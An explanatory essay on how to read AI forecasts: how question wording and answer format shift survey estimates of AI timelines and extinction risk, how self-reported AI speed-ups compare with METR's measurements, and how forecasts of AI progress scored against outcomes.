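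Differences other than the words "task" and "occupation" may explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all jobs, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. That could be a bias, or these people could have thought about the obstacles more carefully.

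### Asking for a year or a probability

Another comparison in the same survey is cleaner because both versions describe the same event. Half the participants received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the year by which they thought the event had each chance of happening. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability that the event would happen by each date. Someone who answers 2040 when asked for the year with a 50% chance should, to be consistent, answer 50% when asked about 2040.

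People who were asked to name years put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, in 2040, while people who were asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, and don't know which version is more accurate. They gave the two equal weight, so the widely quoted date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

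The survey team also calculated a date for human-level performance from participants' accounts of past progress. Participants estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years people gave when asked directly about all tasks, and far from the 93 years they gave for all jobs. This doesn't settle which answer is right, because the estimates of past progress are also subjective and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

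Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly identical. Even the people who were asked about fixed dates in 2023, and so gave later answers, expected such machines sooner than the combined group had in 2022. Researchers' views did shift, although the 13-year change was smaller than the 17-year difference between the two question formats.

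Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024. In *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, Grace (2025) wrote that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, each participant also answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether there was a time limit.

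| Cause and deadline | Participants | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the narrower question received the higher median, as it had in 2022. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, much as adding an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely to the analysts at the forecasting congress.

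The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference, however. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%. A median reaches 10% once half the participants answer 10% or more, and the share who did so rose only from 47% to 51%. For the same reason, a median can stay at 5% while many people change their minds. Which average a headline quotes also matters, since the mean answer to the first question was more than three times the median.

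None of the three versions shows how likely researchers think literal extinction is. "Severe disempowerment" could include a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. Grace notes that some participants' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The 5% therefore refers to a different event from a reader's own probability that everyone will die.

### Percentages and odds

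The effect was far larger in surveys of the public that accompanied XPT. Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, they gave people the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

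Since 5% is 1 in 20, the second answer is 750,000 times lower. A person with a settled view would have given about the same answer both times. Most of these people probably thought something like "possible but very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

This experiment directly tests the idea of correcting judgement with outside statistics. Most such experiments ask about subjects like history or football, but in this one people saw real frequencies before estimating the risk of extinction. Their estimates changed enormously, but the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the frequencies, because Karger and colleagues also changed the answer format.

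The experiment also can't show that the lower answer is better. The lightning statistic helps people grasp how small a chance of 1 in 300,000 is, but it isn't evidence about extinction, because the causes of lightning deaths have nothing to do with what might wipe out humanity. It may simply have worked as an anchor. Someone who feels that extinction is less likely than being killed by lightning will pick a number below 1 in 300,000, whether or not that feeling is sound. A percentage scale can raise answers instead, since people may think first of whole numbers between 1 and 99.

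The answer of 1 in 15 million may be too low. It covers every cause of extinction until 2100, yet Freitas-Groff's lower average for known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks, was about 1 in 270,000 over 50 years, roughly 55 times higher. Those base rates are rough, but they at least concern extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is so unlike past events that no record can supply the odds. If so, past frequencies can't confirm either the low answer or the high one.

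Nobody knows how strongly the format affects experts. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, an employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even if the experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000, much less than the public's did, a 3% risk would become about 1 in 300,000.

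Grace doubts that AI researchers say 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of 1%. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. And researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. The first two points are persuasive evidence against a simple rounding error, but people with only a vague belief might still have picked a different number on a different scale. The third point is weaker, since people who worry about the risk are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

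The commenters disagreed about the cause of the drop. One thought the odds format alone would lower estimates, because people mostly see odds like "1 in a million" in lotteries. Another thought the rare examples mattered more and proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing very small percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples caused the drop, the first group should give much lower estimates. As of October 2025, Grace knew of no other study that had found the effect.

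### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In its first rounds in 2025, LEAP described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any human software engineer. LEAP asked participants what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI's progress. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

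Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted that a guess at the panel's future votes isn't a probability of rapid progress. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, works through the consequences.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is:

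0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so the expert does best by answering 36%, although their own probability is 23%. If LEAP scored the absolute difference between guess and result instead, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the likelier of the two results. Nobody can infer the experts' own probabilities from their answers without knowing what each expert thought of the panel.

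Probably few participants did this calculation. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some participants probably gave their own probability and others a guess at the vote, so the average of 23% may mix the two.

Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count votes and score the forecasts. He added that a stubborn panellist who might choose "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what their colleagues will say. titotal agreed that scoring is valuable but still wanted to know what the experts believed. The suggested remedy was to ask for each person's own probability first, then add a question about the panel that the institute can score.

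The institute revised its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the criticism concerned only one of 18 questions, but considered that question among the most important because few of the others dealt with AI progress as a whole.

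Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of that much progress by 2030 below 1 in 1,000, and argued that calling it "slow" would push people towards expecting more. Because the question asked for the "best match", people who expected even less could choose the slow scenario, but the labels could still have influenced them. Bouchard's forecast already looks far too low for software, since AI agents can now do about a day's work. The objection is stronger for robots, since forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until around mid-2032.

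### LEAP's catastrophe estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophes caused by AI. As in XPT, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a future in which AI remains an assistant to human workers and one in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

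| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional estimates, so anyone using them has to supply their own probability of rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a person who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. At 75%, the result would be 8%. The average of 23% from 2025 can't be used as the chance of rapid progress, since it isn't a probability.

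The 0.08% also shows that experts will give answers well below 1% when the deadline is near. They are therefore less likely to be choosing only among whole percentages, though their answers might still change if LEAP asked for odds.

Estimates also depend heavily on the size of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Someone who hears only that experts expect a major disaster could be thinking of this event or of one that kills 800 million people.

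### How to read a survey median

Who answers can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used almost the same question as the first of AI Impacts' three questions. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who come to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. Some of the gap may also be because the audience answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw slightly different wording.

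Selection could also affect the AI Impacts survey, since only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply, while Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. Grace has good evidence against the first suspicion. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started answering finished, and the median was also 5% among people who had thought little about the effects of superhuman machines. This doesn't rule out every bias, but worried volunteers can't be the reason for the 5%.

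Before adjusting an estimate towards a survey median:

1. Check who answered, how the researchers found them, what share replied and when. Opinions about AI date quickly. In LEAP's eighth round, experts and superforecasters expected a greater impact from AI than they had only nine months earlier.
2. Read the full question. Note the event, the deadline and any assumption, and whether people gave their own belief or a guess at what others would say. Then write down a personal estimate for exactly that event.
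3. Look for any figures that people saw before answering, including example odds, preset years and ranges to choose from.
4. Find out whether other versions of the question gave different results. If they did, use the whole range, and give the survey less weight when the range is wide.
5. Write the personal estimate both as a percentage and as odds. Someone who is comfortable with 2% but finds 1 in 50 alarming has not yet settled on a number.

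## Field studies that compare self-estimates with measurements

Many people who expect fast AI progress draw on their own experience at work. They reason that if AI already makes programmers and researchers much faster, it will help companies build the next AI sooner, and dangerous systems may arrive earlier than past trends suggest. This argument depends on people's sense of how much AI speeds them up, which researchers can check by timing them.

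### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment that METR ran with 16 programmers and the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

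Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 and banning it on 110. The tasks took about two hours on average. At the end, the programmers estimated how much AI had changed their working time. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy.

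| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less time | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less time | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less time | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less time | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | 19% more time | 119 minutes |

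The measurement is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even the low end is far from the saving the programmers believed in. Months of using the tools had barely changed this belief. In ordinary work nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they got no feedback that could reveal the mistake. They could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, as their predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they were wrong about how AI affected the total.

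Outside data would not have helped much here. In one earlier trial, AI sped up programmers building a basic web server by 56%. Paradis, Grey and colleagues tested 96 Google engineers on a more realistic task in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Anyone who used those trials as a reference class would also have predicted a time saving. Averaging the economists' forecasts with the machine learning experts' would not have helped either, because both groups erred in the same direction by almost the same amount.

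Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, though the evidence for that is unclear.

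These results are now dated. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well help on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better tools could speed up even these programmers. But anyone can still use the design to check their own impression, by listing tasks, predicting how long each will take, and flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI on it. A few dozen tasks would reveal only a large effect, since METR's confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide even with 246 tasks.

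### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that allowing AI now cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result is statistically clear, because the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

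METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that its new figures are probably too low because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

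Suppose AI saves a programmer 10% of the time on half of their work and 60% on the other half, for a true overall saving of 35%. If the programmer submits only tasks from the first half, a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of only 10%.

Programmers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had started an AI agent on it and done something else while it ran.

In the 2025 study, programmers' estimates of their speed-up were about 40 points higher than what METR measured. Subtracting 40 points from every speed-up that people report would be unreliable, because the gap came from 16 people and tools that soon went out of date. The second experiment can't supply a new correction, since METR considers it very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

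In May 2026 METR published a survey, as The Next Web reported. Technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to a chart in VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. Nobody timed these workers, and the value of work is not the same as its speed.

### Counting lines of code

Companies can count lines of code more easily than they can time their staff, but the count can mislead. In the 2025 experiment, programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, but they took longer to finish. A manager who looked only at the amount of code would have concluded that AI helped a lot.

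Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would imply for its researchers. One formula he used, from economics, is:

gain in productivity = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that plentiful code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, such as good ideas. If it can't, doing half the work instantly would at most double the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions, and METR (2026) lists verbosity as one reason new code may be worth less than old code.

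### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that the company's agents complete on their own. From March to October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are much more informative than a researcher's feeling that agents have improved, because they specify the length of task and the period.

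The averages depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only the first and last of these, raising the share of monitoring jobs from 20% to 60% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The averages could also understate improvement, since researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work.

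In OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from September, an AI system judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed human intervention, so the November figures for unaided work are more useful. AI judges can be too lenient. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that, on a test made of real freelance jobs, they scored one AI model's work about two and a half times too high and another's about three times too high, though they ranked the models correctly. If OpenAI's judge is also too lenient, the 46% is too high, but the improvement since March could still be real.

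A higher success rate doesn't mean that research as a whole has sped up by the same factor, because people still choose which ideas to pursue and experiments still need computing power. The Russian report also says that OpenAI tracks its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. By that measure, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, while the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

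Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. That share had risen to 26% by August 2026, from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction, with human oversight, so the 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

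### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. In its report, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

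Employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because a personal gain is not a gain for the whole company.

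Both numbers could be right. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes about 54 days, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The employees may also have overestimated, as the programmers did in 2025. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests making such claims concrete by defining a fourfold gain as the benefit the company would get if employees had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

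Anthropic's official estimate, by contrast, seems to have been too low. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR reviewed the report separately and said in November that it understated the acceleration. Some outsiders' estimates were also too low. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So someone who automatically discounts every claim about AI's usefulness can be as wrong as someone who believes them all.

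METR's figure has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. METR saw this difference in 2025, when agents often got the core of a programming task right but left out documentation or tests that the project required. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's time-horizon benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap arises because METR defines task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in a particular field can work much faster.

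If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

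Outsiders can't settle this dispute because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a sensible reason to withhold them, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though it accepts access to their models.

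A forecaster can still use the result if they keep the whole range. Someone who thought a capability was six years away at the old pace would now estimate three years, with a range of two to about four and a half. This assumes that the new pace holds and that the capability resembles the well-specified tasks in the index.

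## Forecasts of AI progress scored against outcomes

The programmers in METR's first experiment might have kept overrating AI if nobody had timed them. People who forecast AI progress get a similar check when a question they forecast resolves. Since 2025, enough questions have resolved for researchers to score several groups of forecasters, though most cover only one to three years.

### The first results from XPT

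XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including some on biological weapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests.

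| Test | What it contains | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for secondary-school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six very hard problems a year for the world's best school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |

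AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Participants had forecast the year this would happen, but their answers can also be scored as if they had been asked whether it would happen by then. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Scoring all four tests this way gives averages of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts.

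The two Olympiad scores look similar because the Brier score differs little between very low probabilities. But the experts gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure. An event with that probability happens about one time in 12, so this result alone would not show that the experts' forecast was unreasonable.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the participants were not generally biased against change, and adjusting all their forecasts toward faster progress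 would have made the climate forecasts worse.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This may help explain why the two groups scored nearly the same overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

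### Why "no change" scored so well

The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule over the 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to about the 84th percentile. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

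"No change" did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A rule can win such a tournament and still forecast AI progress badly. Suppose a tournament has 40 yes/no questions, 36 about rare events that don't happen and four about AI records that do fall. A rule that gives every change a 5% chance scores 0.0025 on each rare event and 0.90 on each AI record, for an average of 0.093. A forecaster who gives 30% to the rare events and 60% to the AI records scores 0.09 and 0.16, for an average of 0.097. The rule narrowly wins overall, but its score on the AI questions is more than five times as bad as the forecaster's.

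A forecast of "no change" suits quantities that have changed little recently. It is a good starting point for the number of nuclear weapons used in war next year, because that number has been zero every year since 1945. The best MMLU score doubled between 2020 and 2023, so the forecast suits it less well.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest gives a fairer idea of how well people can forecast AI over a year. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The figures below come from Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The organisers updated three of the starting figures after OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, in December 2024.

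| Question | Figure in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real problems in Python software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
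| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These medians were closer to the outcomes than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue. They were further off only on public concern, the one quantity in the table that hardly changed.

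The respondents did better on benchmarks than XPT's participants had, possibly because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three and the survey gave them the current scores. They also followed AI closely, which may also have helped. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

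People who already expect fast progress will look skilled in a year when progress is fast. One year of accurate forecasts can't show whether they would also have noticed a slowdown. However, these forecasters' errors were not all in the same direction, since they overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. Among people who answered before the announcement of o3, the median was about 30% below the eventual result, and among people who answered afterwards it was about 10% above it. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect because the two groups' errors offset each other. The benchmark was less than two months old, so there was no trend to extend. Those who answered afterwards had to guess how much to adjust for one impressive result, and they seem to have adjusted slightly too much.

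On Cybench, by contrast, Epoch AI thinks many people went wrong by ignoring the existing trend. They reasoned that the tasks were hard, or that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test for fear of more scrutiny. Both arguments sound sensible, but a forecaster can't work out from either one how many points to subtract.

The outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the models were scored on a slightly different test from the one people had forecast.

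The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the score for answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question was never resolved. Such questions partly test whether people can predict a company's decisions.

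### Old figures and ranges that were too narrow

Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

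Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. Cotra explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the $17 billion figure came from multiplying the survey's figure by a growth rate. Cotra also overestimated results on nearly every benchmark, and noted that people are usually said to do the reverse, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical use. Outside data can anchor a forecast as strongly as a random number can, so forecasters need to check the date of a starting figure before multiplying it.

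Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Overall, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the answer, which is close to 80% and well above the 59% that the trained engineering students in Australia managed on a similar task.

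But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown threefold, most of the revenue ranges would have contained the answer, and the overall share of ranges that did so would have risen. The people who gave ranges may also have been more careful than the rest. Even so, they were clearly too sure about revenue, which grew faster than nearly everyone expected.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

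The best forecasters of benchmarks in XPT showed no agreement about the danger from AI that would give others a reason to listen to them. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks, and found correlations that were close to zero and not statistically significant.

The institute can repeat this comparison when it has more data. Some XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. In mid-2026, the institute also asked LEAP's panel about AI catastrophes, so it can later compare those answers with the panel's accuracy on short-run questions.

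A weak link between forecasting skill and beliefs could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck caused half of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2. Few of the questions were about AI, so someone who understood AI well but not other topics, such as hydrogen prices, would not have stood out.

People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how far benchmark scores reflect progress towards machines that can do everything people can.

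The AI Digest survey fits this explanation. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, and the difference could easily be chance. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland writes that the respondents' median date of 2030 would naively seem to be on track, since they were about right on benchmarks. But because those with later dates were just as accurate, this accuracy gives little reason to prefer 2030 to 2040.

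### The 2026 survey so far

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The survey closed on 25 January. The questions are about outcomes at the end of December, so nobody has scored the answers yet, but early results suggest that some forecasts were too low.

In mid-January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon measured in 2026 would be 24 hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. The record then was just under five hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance to a result below 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher to allow for faster recent progress.

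In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In a follow-up post, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the month-old forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra gave little weight to the 12-hour estimate and was persuaded more by the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, with ten months of progress still to come.

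The measurement's confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR had too few long tasks to say where the model would begin to fail. This uncertainty makes it hard for forecasters to measure their errors and learn from them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

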